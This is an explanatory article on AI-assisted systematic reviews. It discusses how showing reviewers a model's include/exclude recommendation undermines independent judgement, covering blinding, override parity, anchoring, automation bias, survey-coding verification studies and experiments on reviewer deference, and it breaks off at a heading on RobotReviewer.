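# Keeping human assessments independent of the model in AI-assisted systematic reviews: blinding and equal-cost overrides

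## How systematic reviews use independent assessors, and where a model enters

A systematic review finds, selects, appraises and combines all the research on a question, using a method set in advance. Doctors, guideline panels and governments rely on these reviews because they cannot read all the underlying studies. Part of their trust comes from having more than one person judge each study, without seeing each other's decisions until everyone has finished. Each person will miss things, especially when tired, but they may not miss the same things.

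Review teams now use artificial intelligence for some of this judging. Abogunrin, Liu and Zerbini (2026), in *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS*, found 111 health-related reviews that reported using it. A model that reads every abstract can serve as the second assessor. But if the human sees the model's answer first, the review may have only one independent judgement instead of the two its method requires. A team can try to prevent this by hiding the model's answer until the human has decided, or by making it as easy to disagree with the model as to agree.

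### One record's path through a review

Suppose a team is reviewing whether exercise classes prevent falls in people over 65, and a small trial of tai chi is relevant. The team first finds the trial as a *record*, a title or abstract (or both) in a database. The full paper is a *report*, and the trial itself is a *study*, which may have several reports. These definitions come from *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021), the companion paper to a widely adopted standard for writing up systematic reviews.

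At the search stage, a query retrieves records from a database and the team removes duplicates, but nobody judges the records yet. Because teams want every relevant study, they write broad queries and accept many irrelevant results. *Systematic review automation technologies* (Tsafnat, Glasziou and colleagues, 2014) reports that searches can return up to tens of thousands of irrelevant documents, and that sometimes as few as 0.3% of the results are relevant.

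Screening starts with titles and abstracts. According to *Guidance for using artificial intelligence for title and abstract screening* (Hamel, Hersi and colleagues, 2021), two reviewers typically screen the records independently, discuss their conflicts and call in a third person, the adjudicator, when they cannot agree. Many teams reduce this work. In "liberal accelerated" screening, the second reviewer checks only the records the first one excluded. Some teams use a single reviewer, and in one evaluation single reviewers missed an average of 13% of the relevant studies. Even Cochrane (2023), which sets detailed conduct standards for its own health reviews, calls two independent screeners desirable but not mandatory at this stage.

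If the tai chi record passes initial screening, reviewers read the full text against each eligibility criterion. At this stage, Cochrane requires at least two people to work independently, with a procedure for disagreements agreed in advance. It requires this because duplication lowers the risk of mistakes and of one person's biases influencing the selection.

Next, two people separately extract the data, copying out key numbers such as how many participants fell in each group. Cochrane requires this duplication for outcome data, which feed directly into the review's conclusions, and considers it highly desirable for descriptive details like the setting. Finally, as Cochrane also requires, two people independently assess the risk of bias, which is whether flaws in the trial's design or conduct could have distorted its result.

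Cochrane's demand for a second human is weakest at title-and-abstract screening, which is also where models are most used. Abogunrin and colleagues counted 134 uses of AI, of which 88 were at this stage. Most research on the tools also focuses on it. Of the 222 evaluations that Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues collected in *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, 137 examined title-and-abstract screening.

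### Why a wrong exclusion is worse than a wrong inclusion

Suppose the tai chi abstract describes the participants only as "adults attending community clinics". If a reviewer lets it through, the team has to read one more paper in full. If the participants turn out to be 40 years old, the team drops the trial at that stage. Such exclusions are common. Abogunrin and colleagues excluded 11,178 of 11,872 records on title and abstract, read the remaining 694 papers in full, and kept 103.

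If a reviewer screening titles and abstracts guesses that a trial's participants are too young and excludes the record, no later stage looks at it again. Cochrane asks for an explicit reason for notable exclusions at full text but accepts a bare count for exclusions on title and abstract, so readers of the published review will not find the trial listed among the excluded studies. The trial might come back through another paper's reference list or a second report of the same study, but the team cannot count on that.

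*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested how many of the studies included by a human team an open-weight model would keep when it did the screening. The model kept 81% when it screened abstracts and then full texts, and 89% when the researchers skipped the abstract stage and gave it every full text. Skipping that stage more than doubled the running time and raised the cost of converting documents to text about eightfold. When humans made the abstract decisions and the model made only the full-text ones, 92% of the studies were kept.

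Those percentages are *sensitivity*, the share of truly relevant studies that an assessor or a workflow keeps. Many papers call the same quantity recall. Its partner is *specificity*, the share of irrelevant records that the assessor correctly excludes. Take 1,000 records, of which 20 are relevant, and a screener who keeps 18 of the 20 and throws out 931 of the other 980:

- Sensitivity is 18/20, or 90%.
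- Specificity is 931/980, or 95%.

The screener has made 49 wrong inclusions, which mean some extra reading, and two wrong exclusions, which may change the review's answer, particularly if they are large trials. Overall accuracy barely reflects this difference, since a screener who excluded all 1,000 records without reading them would be right 98% of the time and have a sensitivity of zero.

### What PRISMA 2020 means by "independently"

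Under PRISMA 2020, reviewers worked independently if they "were unaware of each other's decisions". Page and colleagues contrast this with an arrangement in which one reviewer screens the records and another verifies the exclusions. Independence in this sense depends on what each reviewer knew when deciding, regardless of how similar their training and blind spots are.

PRISMA is a reporting standard under which authors should state how many reviewers screened each record and each report, whether they worked independently at each stage, and how they settled disagreements. It does not require reviewers to work independently.

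Further items cover automation tools. Authors should explain how a tool fitted into the selection process, for instance whether it excluded records by itself or double-checked human decisions. If they used a classifier built by someone else, they should identify the version, and if it removed records before screening, they should report how many in the review's flow diagram. If they built their own classifier, they should describe how they trained it and any validation they did to check for missed studies. If they used software to rank the records, they should name it and state any rule for stopping screening early. A similar item covers tools for data collection.

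Page and colleagues wrote these items in 2021, before large language models were used in screening. None of the items covers whether the human saw the tool's answer before deciding. A team could therefore comply with all of them, and readers still could not tell whether a human judged each record independently or approved the tool's judgment.

### The roles a model can take

| Role | What the model does | Does the human see its answer before deciding? |
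|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Puts the records in order of likely relevance | Not as a verdict, though a record's place in the queue is a hint |
| Recommending | Proposes "include" or "exclude" for each record | Yes |
| Second reviewer | Casts a vote of its own beside the human's | Not if the software hides the vote until the human has decided |
| Excluding alone | Removes records outright | No human decides |
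| Checking exclusions | Re-reads what a human has already excluded | Not at the first decision, but yes when the human reconsiders |

Ranking is the oldest of these in wide use. The software learns from the reviewers' decisions and keeps reordering the remaining records so that those most likely to be relevant come first. Hamel and colleagues separate two ways of using the result. A team can still screen everything and reach the relevant studies sooner, or it can stop once the software estimates that, say, 95% of them have been found. In the second case, the model alone has in effect excluded the remaining records. *AISysRev* (2025) describes a screening tool that orders papers by a probability of inclusion averaged over several language models. Ranking becomes recommending when a tool shows the reviewer such a probability beside the abstract.

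*Operative Indications for Lateral Compression Type 1 Pelvic Ring Injuries* (Lee and Song, 2026), a review of surgery for a common pelvic fracture, reports that ChatGPT read 116 abstracts and recommended excluding 77. The single human reviewer checked all 77 and confirmed them. Later, a second reviewer, who could not see the earlier decisions, screened a sample that included ten of these exclusions. This reviewer would have sent two of the ten on to full-text review, and both were eligible. The first reviewer then rescreened the other 75 without the model's recommendations and found four more eligible reports. In total, six of the 77 confirmed exclusions were eligible, in a review that ended with 37 reports.

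The case has no comparison group, so it cannot show that the proposals caused the misses. The reviewer might have made the same mistakes working alone, and by the second pass, the reviewer knew there were errors to find. The case does show that a person can check every exclusion and still let many mistakes through.

A model used as a second reviewer replaces one of the two humans. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a model called Robot Screener and a human each screened every record, and scientific staff resolved the conflicts. The model had trained on the humans' earlier decisions and kept retraining as staff settled more records, so the humans had some influence on it. A model can also take over partway through a review. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* describes a review in which a second human verified all exclusions for about the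 first half of the records, then DistillerAI became the second reviewer. Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, kept both humans and tested GPT-5 as an extra screener at the full-text stage.

The value of a second vote depends on how the team combines it with the first. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* distinguishes combining votes "in parallel", where a record goes forward if either the human or the model includes it, from combining them "in series", where both must include it. The parallel rule raises sensitivity but sends more irrelevant papers to full-text review. The serial rule sends fewer irrelevant papers but lowers sensitivity, and it lets a mistaken model exclude a study that the human had kept.

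Letting a model exclude records without a human check saves the most labour and carries the most risk. In the mildest form, such as Cochrane's Screen4Me service, machine learning removes only records that are very clearly not randomised trials, before volunteers and then the review team see the rest. Other teams go further. *Individual versus group-based interventions* let a screening tool discard 3,065 of its 8,052 records as irrelevant. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* proposes automatic decisions only where three language models agree, and leaves the rest to a human.

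Whether this is safe depends on sensitivity, which varies a lot. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* reports sensitivities of 67.5% and 80% for two locally run models and concludes that neither is fit to exclude records unaided. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* reports 90% to 100% for two models across five reviews, while a third, which removed the most work, fell as low as 77%. All five models are well behind the current frontier, so these results are weak evidence of what the best systems could do today, but they show why a team needs to measure sensitivity on its own records first.

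When a model is used as a check, the human judges first, which reverses the usual order. *Clustering-Based Outcome Models for Clinical Studies* (2026) divided the full texts among eight reviewers and also gave them to Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model, with the same criteria. Where Elicit and a reviewer disagreed, selected reviewers discussed the disagreement. Checking exclusions this way can recover a study that a human wrongly excluded. Reviewers see the model's answer only after a human has made a separate judgement.

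### Blinding, overrides and override parity

*Blinding* here means hiding the model's answer from the human, either permanently or until the human has recorded a decision (a *commit-first workflow*). Review teams already use the word for arrangements among people. For example, Covidence's *A practical guide Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2025) lists a switch between blinded and unblinded screening among the protocol changes that a team should document. Blinding suits the second-reviewer role, but it cannot work for recommending as teams usually practise it, because the human is meant to start from the model's proposal.

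An *override* is a human decision that differs from the model's recommendation. Overrides are easy to count, but the counts are hard to interpret. *ARISMA*, a proposed guideline for AI-assisted reviews (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), treats a rising override rate as a signal to recalibrate the model. That makes sense when reviewers are catching the model's errors. In Lee and Song's review, reviewers overrode none of the 77 abstract exclusions, so this rule would not have prompted recalibration.

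*Override parity* means that a given decision takes the reviewer the same effort whether or not it matches the model's recommendation. This is a descriptive label, not an established term in the systematic review literature. Software lacks parity if it accepts a proposed exclusion with one keystroke but requires a typed justification to include the record instead, when including it would have taken one keystroke had the model proposed inclusion. Including and excluding can still require different amounts of effort. For example, a team may require a written reason for every full-text exclusion, as long as it also requires one when the reviewer agrees with the model.

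## Why people lean toward an answer they have already seen

The tai chi abstract describes its participants only as "adults attending community clinics", and the review wants people over 65. A reviewer who has not seen the model's answer would notice that the abstract gives no ages. Many older people attend community clinics, so the reviewer would probably keep the record.

If the line "Exclude: participants not over 65" appears above the abstract, the reviewer starts from that conclusion and checks whether anything is wrong with it, instead of asking whether the trial could be relevant. The word "adults" begins to look like evidence for exclusion, because the reviewer assumes that researchers who had recruited older people would have written "older adults". Nothing in the abstract contradicts the recommendation, so the reviewer confirms it.

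### Anchoring, automation bias and authority

*Anchoring* means giving too much weight to the first answer one sees. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, trace the idea to 1974 work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and cite later evidence that the effect grows when people have little time to decide. The source need not be an expert, so if anchoring explains the reviewer's choice, the same "exclude" from a trainee would have influenced it just as much. A number can also act as an anchor. For example, a reviewer who would have put the chance of relevance at 60% may settle on 30% after seeing the model's 15%.

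*Automation bias* means relying on an automated answer more than its accuracy warrants. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They distinguish errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice without checking it, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. Confirming the wrong exclusion of the tai chi trial is an error of commission. If the software instead flagged doubtful records for a person to check but didn't flag this one, a reviewer who skimmed past it would make an error of omission.

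Earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti summarise found that people rely too much on automation more often when their workload is high and when the machine's answer is hard to verify. Verifying the tai chi exclusion means finding the full paper, so automation bias should be worst on ambiguous records, where a second opinion matters most. Accuracy also makes the bias worse, because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. If a model did as well as the screener in the earlier 1,000-record example, a reviewer checking its exclusions would see about 465 correct ones for every wrong one.

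*Deference to authority* means accepting an answer because its source, such as a professor or a model with a good reputation, seems to know better. If this is why reviewers lean toward an answer they have seen, junior reviewers should defer more than senior ones, and reviewers should be more influenced by a methodologist's "exclude" than by a trainee's.

An experimenter could separate anchoring, automation bias and deference by showing reviewers the same wrong answer under different labels. If only anchoring were at work, the label would make no difference. Automation bias would make reviewers follow an answer labelled "AI" more often than one labelled as coming from an equally accurate colleague, and deference would make them follow whichever source they thought most expert. In everyday screening, all three can affect the same record, so teaching reviewers to be sceptical of AI may reduce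 automation bias without reducing anchoring.

### Dependent verification in survey research

Survey statisticians faced this problem decades before anyone used a model to screen abstracts. Census clerks turned written answers, such as a description of someone's job, into numerical codes, and other clerks checked the codes. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) describes two ways of checking. In *dependent verification*, the checker sees the first clerk's code and decides whether to change it. In *independent verification*, other clerks code the same answer without seeing the first code, and a rule such as a majority vote determines the final one. Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that dependent verification left half of all wrong codes uncorrected.

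Part of the evidence came from a 1967 study of the 1965 Swedish census. Three skilled coders independently coded a sample of forms, and the researchers treated their majority answer as correct. In one subsample, the original clerks had made 19 errors in 1,147 cases when coding each person's relationship to the head of the household, an easy item. Dependent verification reduced these to nine, removing 53% of the errors. For industry, a much harder item, it reduced 80 errors in 548 cases to 53, removing only 34%. Lyberg warns that the majority answer was itself sometimes doubtful, which probably makes the checkers look worse than they were.

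*A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (Harris and French, 1980) examined the coding of causes of death on nearly 9,000 US death certificates. Dependent verifiers, who could see the original codes, missed 369 of 1,180 errors, or 31%. They also marked 357 correct codes as wrong. The two kinds of mistake almost cancelled out, so the verifiers' estimate of the original coders' error rate, 4.24%, was close to the best estimate of 4.27% and did not reveal how many errors they had missed.

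Harris and French cite earlier studies in which dependent verifiers missed 30% to 70% of errors, depending on how difficult the coding was. They suspected that their own verifiers did unusually well because the verifiers knew that the project was special and that someone would review their work. In *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, Harris adds that verifiers in some studies accepted up to 70% of wrong codes but almost never changed a right one, and that dependent checks worked better for plain facts like age or sex than for medical judgements. In *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) report that checkers missed at least half the errors in coding. When field staff were given a list of homes and asked to add any missing ones, they added only 81% of the missing homes.

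These figures overstate the harm of seeing an earlier answer, since a checker working blind would miss some errors too. Harris and French offer a closer comparison. Six experts each coded some batches of certificates after seeing two other coders' answers and some without seeing anyone's, so that every batch went through both procedures. After correction for the experts' own mistakes, the original coders' estimated error rate was 3.60% when the experts could see earlier answers and 4.27% when they could not, so the experts found about a sixth fewer errors when they were not blind.

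The experts listed alternative codes about equally often with access to other people's codes (394 times) and without it (404 times). This is evidence against one innocent explanation for the gap, that seeing those codes taught the experts that more than one could be acceptable. Some of the gap may still come from undetected mistakes by the blind experts.

Automation bias cannot explain the errors that verifiers missed in the death-certificate study, because no machine supplied the first answer. Authority is also a poor explanation, because the verifiers came from the coders with the lowest error rates and were checking the work of ordinary staff. That leaves anchoring and effort, which match the two reasons that Harris and French say researchers give most often: checkers favour the original code in questionable cases, and changing a code takes more work than leaving it alone. Reviewers with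 no special faith in AI are therefore likely to lean somewhat toward an answer it has shown them.

Independent verification was slower and more expensive because clerks had to mask earlier codes, copy the forms or write on separate sheets. Statistics Sweden had nonetheless largely switched to it by 1986. Independent coders still made errors. Lyberg cites tests in which the code they agreed on was wrong in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases, and notes that two coders who stopped reading the instructions too early could outvote a third who had read to the end.

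### Four principles, applied to screening

Lyberg and colleagues wanted to understand how checkers think, hoping to design better dependent checks. Beck and colleagues adapt four principles from the Lyberg paper for people reviewing AI suggestions.

People try to save mental effort. A reviewer can confirm the tai chi exclusion at a glance, but to overturn it they have to notice the missing ages, think about who attends community clinics and perhaps look up the full paper. Extra steps in the software widen this gap. In an experiment with 2,784 people, Beck and colleagues found that participants corrected an AI less often when they also had to supply the right value.

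People also use rules of thumb, such as "the model has been right so far". Beck and colleagues cite research in which users relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Most records in a typical search are irrelevant, so a reviewer working through proposed exclusions may see hundreds of correct ones before reaching the tai chi trial.

Liking or trusting a source can override reasoning about the case. A reviewer who uses the same model every day to draft emails and fix code may bring goodwill toward it to screening, even though its usefulness for those tasks is little evidence that it can judge an abstract that omits the participants' ages.

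Finally, people expect a system to be logical. A reviewer who cannot see why the model excluded the trial may assume that there was a good reason, perhaps that the model recognised the trial and had data on the participants' ages. The model could equally have misread the word "adults". Beck and colleagues did not test this principle, because they could not observe what pattern people thought they saw.

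The principles overlap, and they were first used to describe survey clerks. They are most useful as a checklist for a screening tool, covering how much work an override takes, which records come first, how the tool presents the model, and whether it gives reasons a reviewer can check.

### Two effects of a recommendation

A recommendation could make a reviewer worse at telling relevant records from irrelevant ones, or it could change only how much evidence the reviewer wants before saying "include". Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, measures these two effects separately.

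Imagine that each abstract gives the reviewer an impression of relevance, weak or strong. Relevant records tend to give stronger impressions, but the two groups overlap, and the tai chi abstract sits in the overlap. The reviewer includes every record whose impression passes some threshold. Let H be the share of relevant records the reviewer includes, which is the reviewer's sensitivity, and F the share of irrelevant records included, which is one minus specificity. Then:

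- d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
- c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.9) is about 1.28. A larger d′ means the reviewer separates the two groups better, and a larger c means the reviewer demands more evidence before including a study. Researchers usually call d′ "sensitivity", but that word also means the share of relevant studies kept, so "discrimination" is a safer name.

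Suppose a reviewer working alone includes 90% of relevant records and 20% of irrelevant ones. The figures below are invented and apply to 1,000 records, 20 of them relevant. In the second row, a run of "exclude" recommendations has raised the reviewer's threshold for including a record. In the third, the threshold is unchanged, but the reviewer reads less carefully and is worse at telling relevant records from irrelevant ones.

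| | d′ | c | Relevant records kept | Irrelevant records let through | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 2.12 | −0.22 | 18 of 20 | 196 of 980 | 80% |
| Higher threshold | 2.12 | +0.22 | 16 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 90% |
| Poorer discrimination | 1.68 | −0.22 | 17 of 20 | 262 of 980 | 73% |

Careless reading lowers accuracy, but a higher threshold for inclusion may not. Here the reviewer misses more relevant studies after the shift, yet accuracy rises by ten percentage points because the reviewer also rejects many more irrelevant records. If half the records had been relevant, accuracy would have been 85% both before and after the shift. In either case, a team that tracked only accuracy would not notice that the reviewer was missing more relevant studies.

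Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for threshold shifts of this kind. They recruited 320 people in the UK and analysed data from 290 of them. Participants saw sets of 16 words, some deliberately misleading, and judged whether a given theme was present. They completed ten practice trials with feedback and ten test trials without it. GPT-4 generated the AI's answers, which the researchers fixed in advance so that 70% were correct.

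Benk and Miller randomly assigned people to five groups. One had no AI. Three received a yes-or-no recommendation, which came alone, with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth, "hypothesis-driven" group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but received no recommendation. A screening tool with this design might highlight "adults" and "community clinics", note that the abstract gives no age range, and let the reviewer decide.

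Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the thresholds did. People without AI had a c of about 1.16, meaning that they wanted strong evidence before saying yes. The plain recommendation lowered c by 0.19, the recommendation with exploration tools by 0.21 and the recommendation with an explanation by 0.34. In the hypothesis-driven group, c was 0.09 lower than without AI, which was not a significant difference. This group was the slowest, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision against 28.9 for the plain recommendation.

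The evidence for the hypothesis-driven design is weaker than the evidence that recommendations shift thresholds. Its estimated shift was in the same direction as the plain recommendation's, and the 0.10 difference between them is small relative to standard errors of 0.06. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task discriminated better but had similar thresholds. Their participants were lay people solving word puzzles, so this is weak evidence about trained reviewers.

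In the experiment, a lower threshold meant saying yes more readily, which in screening would mean keeping more records. A tool that mostly recommends exclusion could plausibly have the opposite effect, but the experiment did not test that. If "include" advice lowers a reviewer's threshold and "exclude" advice raises it, a single value of c can hide both shifts. A review team using this method would therefore need to calculate H and F separately for each kind of recommendation.

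### When following the model is rational

Following a model can still be sensible. If a model is right on 95% of a set of ambiguous abstracts, half of them relevant, and a reviewer is right on 85%, with independent mistakes, the model is right in 77% of their disagreements. A reviewer who knows this and always adopts the model's answer will raise their accuracy from 85% to 95%.

Always deferring to the model is rational if it leads to better decisions than the reviewer would make alone, but the review then loses its second judgement. Of every 100 records that the model gets wrong, the reviewer would have got 85 right working alone, but gets none right by always deferring. The reviewer's agreement therefore no longer provides any evidence that the model was correct.

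The sensible choice also depends on how serious each mistake would be. In this example, a trial that the model marks "exclude" and the reviewer would have marked "include" still has a 23% chance of being relevant, so it is well worth reading one more paper.

Dependence on an earlier answer can be partial. The Swedish checkers saw the first clerk's code and still removed a third to a half of the errors. Lyberg concluded that the more accurate clerks should code first if checkers catch half of all errors whoever made them. Suppose one group of clerks errs 20% of the time and another 10%. The final error rate is 5% if the better group codes first and 10% if it does the checking. Managers resisted the idea. The same reasoning favours letting an accurate model go first, provided the human catches a steady share of its mistakes. A team that does this may get good decisions, but it should describe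 the human's role as checking the model's work.

Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between annotators can overstate the quality of their work when the same suggestions have influenced them all. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, describe how repeated exposure to a single source can create an illusion of consensus. Readers who see that "both reviewers agreed to exclude" a study may likewise assume that the reviewers reached two separate opinions, even if one was copied.

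### Ignoring good advice

People also reject advice they should take. Beck and colleagues describe research on *algorithm aversion*, in which people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes avoided it afterwards, even though it outperformed humans overall. For example, a reviewer might stop taking the model seriously because its first recommendation is to include a study of falls in racehorses, then exclude the tai chi trial when the model later correctly recommends including it.

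Romeo and Conti treat over-reliance and under-reliance as opposite forms of badly calibrated trust, and note that a system's first failure can be especially damaging to trust. The same person can show both, because people who are confident in their own judgement and know little about how AI works may accept a model's answer when it matches their own and dismiss it when it could have corrected a mistake.

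Reviewers who distrust the model can still be influenced by it. If seeing "include" makes a reviewer more inclined to exclude, the reviewer's decision still depends on the model's. A reviewer who truly disregards the recommendation judges independently, but the model's answer then helps only if someone later compares it with the reviewer's. A high override rate could come from either of these reviewers, or from one who is catching real mistakes.

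## Experiments with reviewers who see a model's answer

A reviewer who confirms 95 of a model's 100 proposed exclusions may have judged every abstract and agreed with 95 of the proposals, or may have skimmed the list and approved most of it. To find out which, an experimenter has to know how often similar reviewers would have disagreed with the model if they had not seen its answers. The *deference rate*, d, is the share of those would-be disagreements that disappear once the answer is visible. (It has nothing to do with the d′ of signal detection theory.) If seeing an answer never pushes anyone away from it, then:

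- d = 1 − (rate of disagreement when the answer is visible ÷ rate of disagreement when it is hidden)

Suppose reviewers who cannot see the proposals would keep 20 of the 100 records, and reviewers who can see them keep five. Then d is 1 − 5/20, or 75%. If the reviewers would have kept only five anyway, d is zero, although they still confirm 95 proposals. An experiment therefore needs some people who judge without the model, and a record of what the model would have proposed to them. Researchers studying AI-assisted reviews have more often measured speed and accuracy, which can both improve whether or not people defer.

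### The Utrecht experiments

The most direct test is *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a preprint from Utrecht University describing preregistered experiments with 977 people. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see an AI recommend abstracts, see an AI disapprove of them, or see no AI input. Every participant judged some abstracts labelled with a prestigious journal, some with a less prestigious one and some with no journal name.

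The AI's opinion strongly affected people's decisions, and the effect was consistent across the three groups recruited: Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees, and Western professionals. Journal prestige had little influence. Its main effect was that people mistakenly included more irrelevant abstracts when those abstracts carried a prestigious journal's name.

Chance determined which opinion each participant saw, so differences between participants are unlikely to explain the effect. The experiments make it more plausible that ChatGPT's recommendations contributed to the wrong exclusions in Lee and Song's review, though they cannot confirm this for an individual reviewer.

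The preprint describes both the AI's opinion and the journal's name as cues of authority. But only the AI's opinion, such as "recommended", suggests a decision, so anchoring could also explain why the AI had more influence. The experiments cannot separate anchoring from authority, because no group saw the same opinions attributed to a person.

Whether deference does harm depends on whether the AI is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of people working alone would include a certain relevant abstract, and that d is 25%. If the AI recommends excluding the abstract, a quarter of that 80% change their minds and only 60% include it, a drop of 20 percentage points. If the AI recommends including it, a quarter of the other 20% change their minds and 85% include it, a rise of five points. The loss is larger than the gain, but a good model is right much more often than it is wrong, so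 people who defer to it can still make better decisions overall.

The participants only partly resembled working reviewers. Graduate students screen abstracts for many reviews, and professionals may be closer to the senior members of a team. But a working reviewer usually helps pilot the eligibility criteria, discusses early disagreements with colleagues and knows that a missed trial could embarrass the team. This experience and accountability might reduce deference, but probably wouldn't eliminate it. Harris and French's verifiers also knew that someone would review their work, but still missed many errors.

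### Clinicians screening with LEADS

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, built LEADS, a fairly small language model trained on material from more than 21,000 systematic reviews, and tested it with 15 clinicians who knew the subject matter. Each clinician screened studies for ten review topics, choosing ten studies from 30 candidates per topic. They worked without LEADS on half the topics. On the other half, they saw the candidates ranked by LEADS, with its assessment of each eligibility criterion and the explanation it generated.

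With LEADS, the clinicians chose 81% of the studies that the published reviews had included, compared with 78% without it. Their average time per topic fell from 580 seconds to 449. They said that LEADS helped them quickly exclude the studies it scored lowest and safely include those it scored highest, while those in between still needed a closer look. This is a reasonable way to divide attention, but it means that a relevant study gets the least scrutiny when LEADS confidently scores it as irrelevant.

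Humans also excluded nearly all the studies that LEADS excluded, which Wang and colleagues treat as evidence that LEADS is reliable. But where the clinicians had seen LEADS's scores, deference would produce the same agreement, and the comparison of recall and time cannot reveal such deference. A better test would be to run LEADS on the topics that clinicians screened alone, without showing them the output. If clinicians kept 20% of its lowest-scoring studies when they could not see the scores and 5% when they could, d for those studies would be 75%.

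Because every clinician had to choose exactly ten studies, LEADS could change which studies they chose but not how many. The experiment therefore could not have detected whether clinicians became more reluctant to include studies in general, as they might after a run of "exclude" recommendations in a live review. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that screening 30 candidates is unlike screening the thousands in a typical review.

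Wang and colleagues report the largest gains on difficult topics. On topics that took between 12 and 15 minutes, the clinicians found all the relevant studies with LEADS and 74% without it. On topics that took longer, they found 89% and 76%. But Wang and colleagues judged difficulty by how long the clinicians took, and LEADS made them faster. A topic that took 13 minutes with LEADS might have taken 17 without it, so each time band probably contains harder topics in the assisted group, which would make LEADS look worse than it was. However, the clinicians also chose how long to spend, and those who spent 13 minutes despite having help may have been unusually careful, which would make LEADS look better. Because these effects could bias the results in opposite directions, the comparison is hard to interpret.

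The study's data extraction experiment has better evidence of careful checking. Two medical researchers each completed 360 extraction tasks from 90 trial publications, half of them with LEADS's answers as a reference. Their accuracy was 85% with LEADS and 80% without it, and their average time per task fell from 114 seconds to 83. Annotators who checked a separate sample of LEADS's unaided output by hand found about 66% of study characteristics and 57% of trial results correct.

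If LEADS was about as accurate on the 90 publications, the two researchers must have corrected many of its mistakes, because copying all its answers would have left them no more accurate than the model. They said its answers needed checking but helped them find the right passage in the paper quickly. The clinicians who screened studies could not use LEADS in quite this way, because an abstract often lacks the information needed to decide whether a study is eligible.

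### Summaries without a verdict

A model can also help a reviewer without recommending a decision. In *Generative AI-assisted Screening Improves Efficiency in Neurology Systematic Reviews*, Vallamchetla, Abdelkader and colleagues used a language model to summarise each abstract under the PICOS headings (population, intervention or exposure, comparison, outcome and study design). Four neurology trainees independently screened the same 1,003 articles, two with the summaries and two without.

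| Reviewer | Reviews completed before | Saw summaries? | Screening time | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1–2 | Yes | 116 minutes | 100% |
| A2 | 1–2 | No | 463 minutes | 88% |
| B1 | 3 or more | Yes | 90 minutes | 100% |
| B2 | 3 or more | No | 370 minutes | 92% |

These percentages fit a set of about 25 relevant articles, so the two trainees without summaries probably missed three and two of them, respectively. With one person in each position, a difference that small could arise because some trainees were more careful that week. The difference in speed is harder to dismiss, since the assisted trainee was about four times faster in both pairs. B1 spent an average of five seconds per article, which is barely enough to read a summary, let alone the abstract.

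The trainees had no verdict to defer to, but the two who used summaries relied on the same model to summarize the abstracts. If the summary of the tai chi trial gave its population as "adults" and left out "attending community clinics", both would miss the clue that older people might have taken part. They would then make the same mistake even if neither knew the other's decision, and they would still count as independent under PRISMA.

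There is no sign that this happened in the neurology review. Both assisted trainees found every relevant article and made almost no wrong inclusions, so the summaries must have preserved most of what mattered. To see how reviewers cope with a bad summary, researchers would need articles whose summaries left out or distorted something important. Vallamchetla, Abdelkader and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI-Assisted Title and Abstract Screening*, published the summaries alongside each trainee's decisions and the correct classifications, so others can look for such cases. But the assisted trainees made too few mistakes for researchers to learn much about the causes from this dataset.

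### Self-reported trust in CoSLR

In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked people how much they trusted a model's unchecked work. Their system, CoSLR, uses language models to draft research questions, write search queries, analyse papers and produce a report. It stops three times for the researcher's approval, once each for the search strategy, the selection of papers and the final report. A single confirmation is enough to continue. Sixty-three people, mainly students and researchers in software engineering, tried the system for about 15 minutes and then filled in a questionnaire.

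Of the 63 participants, 22 rated their trust in the summaries and reports "without additional human checking" at four or five on a five-point scale, 22 chose the midpoint, and 19 chose one or two. People who expected CoSLR to save them more time tended to trust it more, with a modest correlation of 0.30. High trust was less common among those who identified as researchers (30%) than among the others (43.5%), but with so few people this difference could easily be chance.

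About 70% of participants also wanted more opportunities to intervene by hand, for example during screening. In written comments, participants asked for clearer links between the generated text and its source papers, which would make the text easier to verify. Participants generally liked the system, but trust in unchecked output received the lowest average score of any positively worded question.

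None of this shows whether people would defer to CoSLR. Islam and colleagues did not observe anyone checking its output, and they warn that participants may have taken "additional" to mean checking beyond the three approval points. They also did not measure the output's accuracy, so they cannot say whether the 22 people with high trust trusted it too much. The study is better evidence about attitudes after a first impression. A later trial of RobotReviewer illustrates that attitudes are an uncertain guide to what people do with a model's answer.

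### RobotReviewer in 2019 and 2022

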